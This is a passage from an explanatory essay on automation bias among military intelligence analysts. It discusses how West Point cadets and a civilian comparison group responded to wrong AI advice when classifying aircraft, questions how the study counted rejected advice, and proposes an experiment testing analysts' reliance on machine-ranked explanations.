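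A clinician who overlooks the fourth diagnosis may need a better display, while an analyst with more messages than they can read needs more time, more colleagues or a better ranking. Nobody learns what was in the unopened messages, so the ranking program's mistakes can go unnoticed for years. An agency could check for them by having analysts open a few low-ranked messages chosen at random each day.

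Anchoring is still possible among the messages the analyst does open. If the first one suggests that someone is smuggling weapons, the analyst may read an ambiguous later message about the same person as confirmation. The results of Cheikes and colleagues make this plausible, but the researchers did not test it with a queue.

### Advice from a machine

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to advice from AI. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify each picture of an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education and had done the same task in 2022. That group came from *Bending the Automation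 Bias Curve* (2023), a study by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Among all 9,000, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with the least experience tended slightly towards distrust.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These figures understate the effect of wrong advice because they include trials in which the advice was correct. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated switching rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

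Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage. Skill at the task could also explain some of it. In practice rounds, cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the other group, which is about what they would get by guessing. People who are guessing have no reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The adjustment for practice scores should remove part of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

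Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this may reflect how the trials were counted rather than widespread distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis limited to trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it includes 516 trials by cadets. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include nearly all of them, and to count people who already agreed with correct advice as having rejected it. If so, the 45% can't show how often anyone turned down good advice.

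Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The comparison group switched almost equally often in both cases. Paying attention to testing couldn't improve anyone's answers in the experiment, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. It would help an analyst decide when to defer in real work, provided the agency has measured the program's accuracy.

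The cadets spent a few seconds on a picture, whereas intelligence analysts may spend days studying a brigade's movements. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

None of these experiments gave analysts a machine-ranked list. The analysts who judged the captive's tribe, the enemy's route and the explosion had no advice from a program, and the cadets received one suggestion at a time. There is therefore no measurement of how often analysts adopt a wrong top explanation, drop a correct view because of a list, or fail to use a correct explanation lower down.

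The tribe problem would be a good place to start measuring these rates because it has a known best answer. Analysts could choose a tribe before and after seeing a program's ranking, which would put Conda first for some analysts and third for others. A control group would see no ranking. A second version could drop the truth serum and warn analysts that the captive may be lying, to test whether they trust the ranking less when an adversary could have influenced it.
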